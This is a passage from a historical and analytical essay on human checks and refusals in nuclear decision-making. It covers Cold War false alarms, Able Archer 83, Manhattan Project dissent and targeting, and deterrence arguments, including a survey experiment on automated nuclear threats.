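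In the early hours of 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty officer still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required this after any indication of an attack. Twelve minutes into the incident, the Pentagon's screens also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards they showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

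Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and the attack data differed from post to post. As on 9 November, recognizing the error did not require an unusually perceptive officer.

Procedure also caused some of the trouble. To make sure everyone knew there was no threat, the Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency call. The conference was also the signal for the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the plane took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. On 6 June the same fault sent the bomber crews to their aircraft again.

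NORAD's staff could not see the false messages because their own screens received the data by another route, so engineers gave them a display of NORAD's outgoing messages. SAC changed its instructions so that duty officers would normally compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. A Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff also told commands to confirm a threat before moving forces. Both new instructions let officers use their judgement before taking the first precautionary step, which the old instructions had barely allowed.

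Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had at no point been close to nuclear war, because trained people evaluated the data at every step. But the Stanford professor Scott Sagan argues, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that officers might have been jumpier and sent the bombers into the air if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment or the two countries had been in a crisis. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 are only partly reassuring, because the checks worked in fairly calm times.

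### General Perroots and a real Soviet alert

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, an American general had to judge a warning that was partly true. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some Soviet leaders feared the West would use such an exercise as cover for a first strike. Soviet forces, including an air army in Eastern Europe, went on higher alert.

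Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and reported it to his commander, General Billy Minter. Minter asked whether they should raise their own forces' readiness. Perroots advised against it because there was too little evidence, and suggested they keep watching. Minter agreed, and the Soviet forces later stood down. If the Americans had raised their readiness, nervous Soviet officers could have taken it as confirmation that the exercise was cover for an attack.

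According to Chatham House, the two generals departed from standard procedure, which would have required them to alert their superiors, who would then have decided whether to raise the alert level. The American system for detecting preparations for war had given no warning, which Perroots later attributed to a fault in the distribution of intercepted communications. This case is a better example than Petrov's of a decision that depended on individuals, although it involved two people, and Minter rarely gets credit for his part.

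Perroots's advice during Able Archer is a less convincing example of good judgement. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that he had acted on "instinct, not informed guidance". In a report at the end of his posting, Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised had he known the full scale of the Soviet alert, which he learned only later. A better-informed officer might have recommended a response and made the situation worse. It is also unclear how much danger there was, since Soviet leaders' memoirs hardly mention Able Archer and historians still argue about whether those leaders expected an attack.

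### Why a perfect record proves little

The officers who dismissed these alarms were right every time, but their record is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. False alarms are so much more common than attacks that an officer who judges an alarm false will nearly always be right.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is one real attack for every 100 false alarms, so the odds of a real attack are 1 to 100 when the siren sounds. If the screen then shows only five missiles, and this pattern is 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack, the odds fall to 1 to 5,000.

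Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose there were 50,000 false alarms and 500 real attacks. If 10% of the false alarms and 0.2% of the attacks showed five missiles, that would be 5,000 false alarms and one attack.

The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. If a crisis makes an attack ten times likelier, the odds start at 1 to 10 and end at 1 to 500. Petrov's own estimate of 50/50 is hard to reconcile with these odds. If he thought five missiles were 50 times likelier in a false alarm than in a real attack and still ended at even odds, he must have started at 50 to 1 in favour of an attack. He probably didn't calculate anything and used "50/50" to mean that he didn't know.

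Even when an attack is unlikely, what an officer should report also depends on the consequences of each possible mistake. Under launch on warning, confirming a false alarm could start a nuclear war. If Podvig is right about the Soviet posture, confirming one would have led at worst to a preliminary command, while dismissing a real attack might have left Soviet forces unprepared when the warheads arrived. The Soviet leadership worried enough about being unable to order retaliation that it developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic launch system.

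Now imagine three officers who each judge 101 alarms, of which 100 are false and one is real. These numbers are invented too.

| Officer | False alarms dismissed | Real attacks reported | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 1 | 100 of 101 (99%) |
| Skilled but fallible | 98 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 99 of 101 (98%) |
| Never wrong | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 101 of 101 (100%) |

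An officer who dismisses every warning needs no skill, yet until a real attack comes, his record is perfect and slightly better than a skilled officer's. His superiors would learn the difference between the two officers only when the attack came, and by then it would be too late to replace him.

The actual American record has the same problem. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences that command posts held in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. An officer who had answered "no attack" all 147 times would never have been wrong. Four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, but none led to a missile attack conference, the third and highest level, which brings in the president.

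The checks officers made before they dismissed an alarm are better evidence of skill. Petrov compared the satellites and tried to get visual confirmation, which a man who dismissed alarms out of habit probably would not have done. The alarm of November 1979 was, by accident, quite a good test, because the officers saw a convincing attack and did not know it was a simulation. They took it seriously enough to start the alert procedures and found the discrepancies in about a minute.

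Even that test shows only that the officers could recognise a false attack. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers who handled the 3 June alarm well could have dealt with a real attack that began with the same sort of stray data. They had no answer, and the historical record can't provide one because every alarm in it was false.

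## Scientists and officials who objected inside the Manhattan Project

The scientists who objected to the atomic bomb in 1944 and 1945 understood it better than most of the men who decided to use it, but none of them was in a position to stop its use. Arkhipov could interrupt a captain, and Petrov could report that an alarm was false, but a physicist in Chicago could only resign, which would delay nothing, or write a protest and hope that somebody passed it on. The people who did stop atomic attacks in the summer of 1945 were Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who took Kyoto off the target list, and President Truman, who halted the atomic bombing on 10 August. The physicists may have come close to having a veto three years earlier, when only they could work out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

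### Joseph Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he explains that he joined the project because he feared a German bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, remark over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Towards the end of the year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to go home.

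The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented some of the conversations in it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless. But Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, even with permission from James Chadwick, the head of the British delegation. The chief let him go on condition that he told nobody why. Their cover story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

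Rotblat's resignation removed one physicist from the project. It might have had more effect if his colleagues had heard his reason, since many of them were working mainly out of fear of Germany. Groves's biographer Stan Norris wrote in a comment on a blog post by Alex Wellerstein that Groves also tried to limit the news that there was no German bomb so that the scientists would keep working. Still, Rotblat did not think many others were ready to leave. Some told him they wanted to see whether the theory worked, some hoped the bomb would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

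Rotblat's motives for leaving may have been more mixed than he suggested. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Chadwick pushed Rotblat out. French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, a known communist, which had caused a row between London and Washington. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from his delegation, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also finds that some of Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with his account.

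Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version, but no less noble. Rotblat could have wanted to leave for moral reasons while Chadwick was glad to see him go. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, on the US Department of Energy's history site, still describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos on moral grounds.

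### The Franck Report and the scientific panel

Scientists could organise protest more easily at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where they had largely finished their main wartime work. They were reacting to advice the government had already received from the Interim Committee, the advisory group on atomic energy that Stimson chaired. On 31 May 1945 the committee discussed how to use the bomb for the greatest psychological effect. According to the notes in Burr (2005), *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, its members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The next day they concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

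Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project and sat on the committee's four-man Scientific Panel, briefed his staff on 2 June. By 11 June seven of them, chaired by the physicist James Franck, had written a reply. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, did not claim any authority on national policy. Their argument was mostly strategic and went roughly as follows:

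- Other countries knew the basic physics and would have bombs within a few years. Secrecy could not prevent this, and neither could control of the uranium supply.
- A larger American stockpile would not make the country safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first.
- Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust the United States.
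- The United States should first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. It might use it on Japan later, with their approval and that of the American public, perhaps after an ultimatum.

Franck and his colleagues also argued that if an agreement was hopeless, the United States should delay the first explosion for as long as possible, because it would start an arms race and a delay would lengthen the American lead. But this also counted against a public demonstration, so their two arguments led to different policies. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

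The Scientific Panel disagreed. Its members were Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They told the Interim Committee that scientists' opinions differed and that some wanted a purely technical demonstration. But the panel could not think of one likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also leaned towards the view that using the bomb would improve international prospects.

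The objection reached the Interim Committee only as a summary from men who rejected it. Compton was also the superior of the people who had written the report. An army censor later altered the copies. Franck and his colleagues had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censor replaced this with a milder phrase about military tactics. He also blacked out at least one whole sentence.

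Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, had much better access than the scientists. He sat on the Interim Committee and dissented from its advice to use the bomb without warning. According to the historian Alice Kimball Smith, he met Truman in July and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion of Japan unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the question of invasion carefully. Bard's experience suggests that the scientists' lack of access to the president was not the only reason they failed.

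### Thirteen days for a petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had also worked on the Franck Report, tried to reach the president. He had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the 1939 letter from Albert Einstein that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to show it to Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Szilard then wrote a petition.

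The first version of Szilard's petition, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It gathered 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard wanted broader support, so he rewrote it instead of submitting it. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

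Szilard and 69 others signed the final version of his petition in Chicago. Gest, who signed as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, describes the petition's reception there in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. He later counted 67 Oak Ridge signatures in the National Archives, which brings the total to 137. Other accounts give different totals, partly because several drafts were circulating.

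Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. It went from Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge at Oak Ridge, then to Groves, and then to Stimson's office. The order to drop the bomb went through the War Department in the same two weeks.

| 1945 | The petition | The order to use the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Szilard gives it to Compton | |
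| 22 July | | General Marshall, the army chief of staff, asks for a draft |
| 24 July | | His deputy cables him a draft written by Groves |
| 25 July | Nichols sends it to Groves | Stimson approves the draft, and the order goes to the air force |
| 1 August | It reaches Stimson's office, where his assistant files it as secret | |
| 6 August | | An American bomber destroys Hiroshima |

The order got from Marshall's request to the general who would carry it out in three days, even though Marshall and Stimson were in Germany for the Potsdam conference, while the petition took 13 days to reach a file. By then the order was a week old. Gest believes Groves devised the petition's roundabout route. The route was also the normal chain of command, but that hardly explains why Groves had the petition for most of a week when he had drafted an order in two days.

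Nichols recommended forwarding the petition to Truman "with the proper comments". He thought this would help confine scientists with political ideas to proper channels, where they would not endanger security. So even an officer willing to let the president see the protest valued the official route as a way to control the protesters.

Other barriers kept the number of signatures down. Groves insisted on compartmentalisation, telling each worker only what the job required. Many did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so they could not object to using it. At Oak Ridge, the military authorities stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in, but Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin's view that Teller may have agreed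 with Oppenheimer at the time.

Because the project was classified, objectors could appeal only to people with clearance, who were in practice their own superiors. They could not go to a newspaper or most members of Congress without risking prosecution. Using official channels was also risky. On 4 July, while the petition was circulating, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

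When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it reclassified as secret. The officer who wrote to Szilard assumed that Groves did not want readers to conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition remained secret until the late 1950s.

### The case for secrecy and for using the bomb

Groves had good reasons to keep secrets. A wartime leak could have given Japan time to prepare or helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing information to the Soviets. The officers at Oak Ridge were right that a petition travelling between laboratories revealed roughly how far the work had got.

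Compartmentalisation also limited what the scientists knew about the war. Few of them had seen the plans to invade Japan or the intercepted Japanese diplomatic messages. They were experts on what the bomb would do, but not on whether Japan would surrender without it. Oppenheimer told Teller that scientists knew too little about politics to apply this kind of pressure, but he weakened that argument by advising the Interim Committee to use the bomb.

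Stimson later argued that only a tremendous shock would make the emperor and his military advisers surrender, and that such a shock would save many times the number of lives it took, both Japanese and American. A failed demonstration might have encouraged Japan to hold out. Stimson's argument was serious and many scientists accepted it, though historians still disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered soon anyway.

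Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago scientists in July. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) records 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
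| Demonstrate it in the United States to Japanese representatives, then offer a chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it | 3 | 2% |

The first three options, which all allowed eventual full use of the bomb, received 131 votes (87%). But 127 people (85%) chose something other than immediate use in the most effective way. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could mean bombing a naval base or an empty stretch of coast, and someone could even have argued that Hiroshima qualified.

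The petition probably would not have changed Truman's mind even if he had read it in time. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China set out terms for Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration, which the Japanese government publicly dismissed. Truman could have replied that he had now met Szilard's main condition. Szilard could have objected that the terms were hardly public "in detail", because the declaration did not mention the atomic bomb and left the emperor's future unclear, but the delay prevented that argument from taking place.

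### An order that did not need the president

The order of 25 July shows how little the army needed from Truman. It directed General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific, to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed visual bombing. He was to drop further bombs on those cities as soon as the bombs were ready. The order cited the approval of Stimson and Marshall and, as Knight-Boyle quotes it, did not mention the president.

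On 31 July Stimson wrote to Truman about the public statement Truman would make after the attack. He said he was hurrying because he had learned only the day before that the bomb might be dropped as early as 1 August. Truman would probably not have needed to be told this if he had been personally ordering the attack.

Truman knew about the plan and approved of it in general. Groves described the president's part as "noninterference", and historians disagree about whether it amounted to a decision. Burr notes that Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz think Truman made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and warfare, while Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the bomb would and should be used. Wellerstein says that Truman gave no positive order and may not have known that a second bomb would follow so soon.

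Truman had a formal veto because he could have stopped the bombing at any point, but the plan would go ahead unless he acted. When a plan proceeds by default, a leader who is busy, badly informed or undecided has the same effect as one who agrees.

### Kyoto

Stimson interfered in the choice of targets. In May the committee of officers and scientists had put Kyoto at the top of its list. Japan's former capital had about a million people and little bomb damage. Groves wanted to attack it partly because a city that large would show the full effect of the bomb.

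According to Groves's 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Stimson asked to see the target list, and Groves tried to put him off by saying that Marshall had to see it first. Stimson insisted and, after seeing it, rejected Kyoto because of its history and its importance to Japanese culture.

Groves raised the matter repeatedly over the following weeks. On 21 July Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, cabled him at Potsdam that his military advisers still favoured Kyoto as their first choice. Stimson refused again. Three days later he secured Truman's support, arguing that destroying Kyoto would cause such bitterness that the Japanese might side with the Soviet Union after the war. The order of 25 July did not include Kyoto.

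Stimson's veto worked largely because of his position and timing, rather than the quality of his argument. The army wanted his approval for the order, and he saw the target list early enough to change it. He was two levels above Groves, who could keep asking but could not bypass him. Franck and Szilard had none of these advantages.

Stimson saved Kyoto, but he did not reduce the number of bombs. Nagasaki was added to the target list late, after he had ruled out Kyoto. On 9 August the second bomber diverted from Kokura to Nagasaki because of smoke and cloud, and its bomb killed tens of thousands of people there.

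Stimson's talk with Truman may also have left the president with a false impression. Truman wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be purely military and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. Wellerstein argues in "The Kyoto Misconception" that Truman came away thinking Hiroshima was a military base rather than a city. If so, Truman's only known serious discussion of targets may have made him less likely to question the rest of the list.

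### The order of 10 August

Japan's conditional offer to surrender reached Washington early on 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing. The same day, Groves reported to Marshall that another bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that the bomb was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President".

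Truman told his cabinet that morning that the war would continue at its present intensity but without more atomic bombs. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids". Knight-Boyle thinks the surrender offer probably influenced the timing. The offer certainly made waiting easier, since a third bomb might no longer be needed.

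Until 10 August, the air force would drop each new bomb when it was ready unless Truman intervened. A handwritten sentence that day reversed the default, so the air force could drop another bomb only if he approved it. His successors' sole authority over nuclear weapons, first written down as policy in 1948, grew out of this order.

Japan surrendered on 14 August, before the next bomb was due, so no commander ever had to obey the order with a bomb ready, clear skies over a target and no word from the president. The order still let Truman refuse without any special effort, which he had not been able to do in July.

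### The calculation that could have stopped the bomb

In July 1942 a few theoretical physicists may have been able to stop the whole project because of what they knew, even without the official authority that Stimson and Truman had. Oppenheimer had gathered them in Berkeley to study how a bomb might work, and Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could ignite the air.

Nitrogen makes up nearly four fifths of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy. If this energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction might spread around the world. The physicists worried similarly about hydrogen in the oceans.

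The answer depends on two rates. Fusion adds energy to a pocket of hot air, while radiation carries energy away. The reaction can keep itself going only if

energy gained from fusion each second > energy lost each second.

Hans Bethe, another member of the group, went through Teller's figures and soon concluded that the air would not burn. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so they assumed a high rate to be safe. Even at that rate, they found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion released it.

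The claim that a different answer would have stopped the project comes mainly from Compton. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he describes how Oppenheimer came to Michigan, where Compton was on holiday, to warn him that the bomb might ignite the air or the sea. Compton says they agreed that nobody should build it unless the theorists could firmly establish that it would not. He thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk ending human life.

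In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton that gave a different rule. In her version, he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. This rule allowed the work to go on despite a known risk, as long as it was small enough, whereas the first rule would have let a theorist who was merely unsure stop the bomb.

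The figure of three in a million is probably wrong. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss, and their ratio is not a probability. Bethe rejected the figure in the 1970s and said the reaction had never been a real possibility.

Compton's own account is more believable but hard to confirm. Robert Serber, who was also at Berkeley, agreed that Oppenheimer had told Compton about the problem. But Serber remembered Bethe settling it quickly, and complained that it kept coming up because Compton had let it get into a document that went to Washington. Compton wrote his account 14 years later, and no wartime record of his agreement with Oppenheimer seems to have surfaced.

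If Compton remembered correctly, the theorists had a conditional de facto veto, because they could have stopped the bomb by declining to say that it was safe. Unlike Franck and Szilard, they were answering a question their superior wanted answered, and answering it was plainly part of their job. But the veto depended on Compton keeping his word, and he did not control the whole programme. Groves took charge of it that September. There is no sign that anyone suspended work while the theorists calculated. A frightening answer would have led to much rechecking before anyone cancelled the project.

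The people checking the danger were also few, and they wanted to build the bomb. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished their report a year after the first nuclear test, and they still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They were right that the bomb would not ignite the air, but bomb designers working under the same secrecy later made a serious mistake about another reaction. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Bravo produced about two and a half times the expected yield because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

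## Why deterrence and civilian control work against refusal

Governments have two good reasons to stop officers from vetoing a nuclear launch. An enemy who expects refusals has less reason to fear retaliation, and a general who overrules an elected leader is himself a danger. Both reasons count mainly against vetoes by subordinates, and leaders have usually wanted to keep their own, so neither reason makes it inevitable that people will disappear from the chain of command.

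### Refusing a justified order

An officer who is ready to refuse a mistaken order may also refuse a justified one, and may be unable to tell them apart. Arkhipov and Petrov are easy to admire because the attacks they dealt with were not real.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who has studied civilian control of the military for more than 30 years, told the US Senate that other countries would have a powerful incentive to strike first in a crisis if they believed that a clever attack could make the American arsenal unusable (*On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2017). He was referring to the whole command system, but the point applies to people as well as equipment, because an officer who refuses an order on grounds of conscience helps an attacker as much as a broken cable does.

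To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each officer decides independently and would go along with a mistaken launch 1% of the time and refuse a justified one 10% of the time.

| Who must agree to launch | Mistaken launch goes ahead | Justified launch fails |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1% | 10% |
| Both of two officers | 0.01% | 19% |
| Either of two officers | 1.99% | 1% |

If two officers made errors independently, giving the second a veto would make a mistaken launch a hundred times less likely, but would nearly double the chance that a justified one fails. Letting either officer launch alone would have the opposite effect. Real officers look at the same screens and have the same training, so a second person would probably change both figures by less.

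In quiet times, a 19% chance of failure would hardly tempt anyone to attack, since the attacker would still face an 81% chance of losing his country. A crisis is different, because he may think that war is coming anyway. Let *r* be the chance that refusals prevent retaliation, and *p* the chance that the other side will attack if he waits. If he would lose about as much in either case, striking first looks better to him once

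*p* > 1 − *r*.

The leader would have to be more than 99% sure that an attack was coming if *r* were 1%, but only 81% sure if *r* were 19%. A frightened leader could reach the lower figure more easily.

Deterrence is the best argument against vetoes, but it applies mainly to people whom every launch order must pass through. If one submarine captain refuses, the other submarines can still fire, so the enemy gains little, but if the only person who can pass on the order refuses, nothing fires. An enemy might also try to kill that person first, which Wellerstein counts among the arguments for leaving the decision to a single leader. He is not fully convinced, because the United States accepts coded locks and two-person rules, which also add complications that could worry a nervous planner.

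### Killing the leader first

An enemy who kills the president before an order goes out could prevent retaliation without anyone refusing. *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (Davis, 2019) describes two ways to ensure that someone with authority can still order retaliation. The government can keep its leaders alive long enough to decide, or it can delegate the decision in advance. If it doubts that its leaders would survive the attack, it has to help them decide before the warheads land, which leaves little time for anyone to object. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the American launch system is "not designed to debate the decision".

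The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) records the hearing where Feaver testified, the committee's first on the subject since 1976. Its chairman, Bob Corker, said that the need to launch before Soviet warheads landed had left no time for debate. Benjamin Cardin, the senior Democrat, accepted that history but thought a nuclear war was now more likely to grow out of a conflict with a smaller power such as North Korea, which would give the president time to consult Congress. The shortage of time is a good reason for one person to decide during a massive Russian attack, but American presidents have the same power when nobody is attacking.

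Davis, a former senior Pentagon official who supports modernising the arsenal, goes further than Cardin. He thinks the United States could reasonably wait many hours before answering even a surprise attack, and he would keep quick-launch procedures only for times of extreme alert.

The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its leaders with a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, once somebody had activated Perimeter, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it would transfer launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker, who could still refuse to launch.

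### Throwing away the steering wheel

Deterrence theory also gives a reason to remove that last person. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of Cold War strategy, compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out the window should win, because the other driver then knows that only he can prevent the crash.

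A leader who threatens nuclear war would probably destroy his own country by carrying out the threat, so his opponent may assume that he is bluffing. He can make the threat more believable by giving up some control over whether it is carried out, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". By this logic, anyone who can still refuse to launch weakens the threat, because the opponent can hope that person will refuse. A computer would not refuse a suicidal launch unless somebody had programmed it to take this into account.

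Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on British MPs and members of the public. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin controlled the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed his order.

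Each person in the two public surveys read only one version. The first survey included a sentence saying that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the second survey, in case it had exaggerated the effect, and used the milder wording for the MPs too. The MPs read both versions in random order, because a sample of 117 is too small to split into two groups and still detect modest effects.

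The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the one Putin controlled.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
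| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. Between 42% and 47% still supported military action. Automation did not significantly increase how threatening people found Russia or how willing they were to spend money on defence, perhaps because any nuclear threat already alarmed them. Putin would therefore have gained some leverage without provoking a much stronger reaction against Russia.

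The MPs were less willing to fight when the threat was automated, although they thought Russia equally likely to carry out either threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, or that they expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down to a machine. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results. If the second is right, automation deterred the MPs by giving them an excuse to back down.

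The summary in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the automated threats as more credible and better at making respondents back down, but only the first survey clearly found both effects. An earlier version of the research paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), more cautiously claimed an advantage only "in a limited set of circumstances".

A real government would also struggle to reproduce the experiment's conditions. The respondents learned from their own intelligence agencies that the order was genuine, whereas Putin would have to convince a sceptical NATO that he had turned the system on and would not turn it off.

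The experiment also compared a machine with Putin, not with a Russian officer who might disobey him, so it is direct evidence about removing the leader from the decision and only indirect evidence about removing a subordinate like Arkhipov. The same logic should apply to subordinates, because a threat is more believable if nobody in the chain can back out of it. But respondents may have assumed that Putin's officers would obey him anyway, in which case removing them would add very little to the threat's credibility.

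### From restraint to speed

Even if deterrence didn't matter, there would be a good case against letting generals veto a launch. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Strategic Command. Wellerstein observes that relying on the military for the veto arguably violates civilian control of nuclear weapons. Generals would also have been a poor safeguard for much of the Cold War, because presidents several times had to restrain military advisers who were keener than they were to use the bomb.

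President Truman worried about overeager officers. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, his defence secretary, James Forrestal, wanted to move the country's atomic bombs from the custody of a civilian commission to the armed forces. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

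That September, the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of NSC-30, which left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". This put in writing the control Truman had taken with his stop order of August 1945. In 1946 he had claimed that "by law" only the president could authorise their use, but Wellerstein finds no American law that sets out who may order a nuclear attack. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the president only the power to transfer weapons from civilian to military custody.

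Knight-Boyle shows how the argument for sole authority changed. Truman wanted one civilian in charge so that nobody would use the bomb unnecessarily, and his reasons had little to do with speed. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it needed two hours, and long-range missiles later cut the available time to minutes. Officials now defend the same rule mainly because one person can order the bomb's use quickly.

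American presidents also refused to let allies have a veto. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 had given Britain a formal one by requiring the United States and Britain to get each other's consent before using atomic weapons against another country. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cancelled that veto. In November 1950 Truman said that the use of nuclear weapons in Korea was under "active consideration", and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. Truman would say only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Later agreements with Britain and NATO promised consultation only if time or circumstances allowed.

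### Officers who could start a launch

Feaver distinguishes between assertive and delegative control of nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, which favours the "never" side of the dilemma, leaders use civilian custody, locks or strict rules to stop officers from using the weapons without permission. Under delegative control, which favours the "always" side, leaders trust officers with more decisions about using the weapons, so that they can still be used if the leaders are dead or out of reach.

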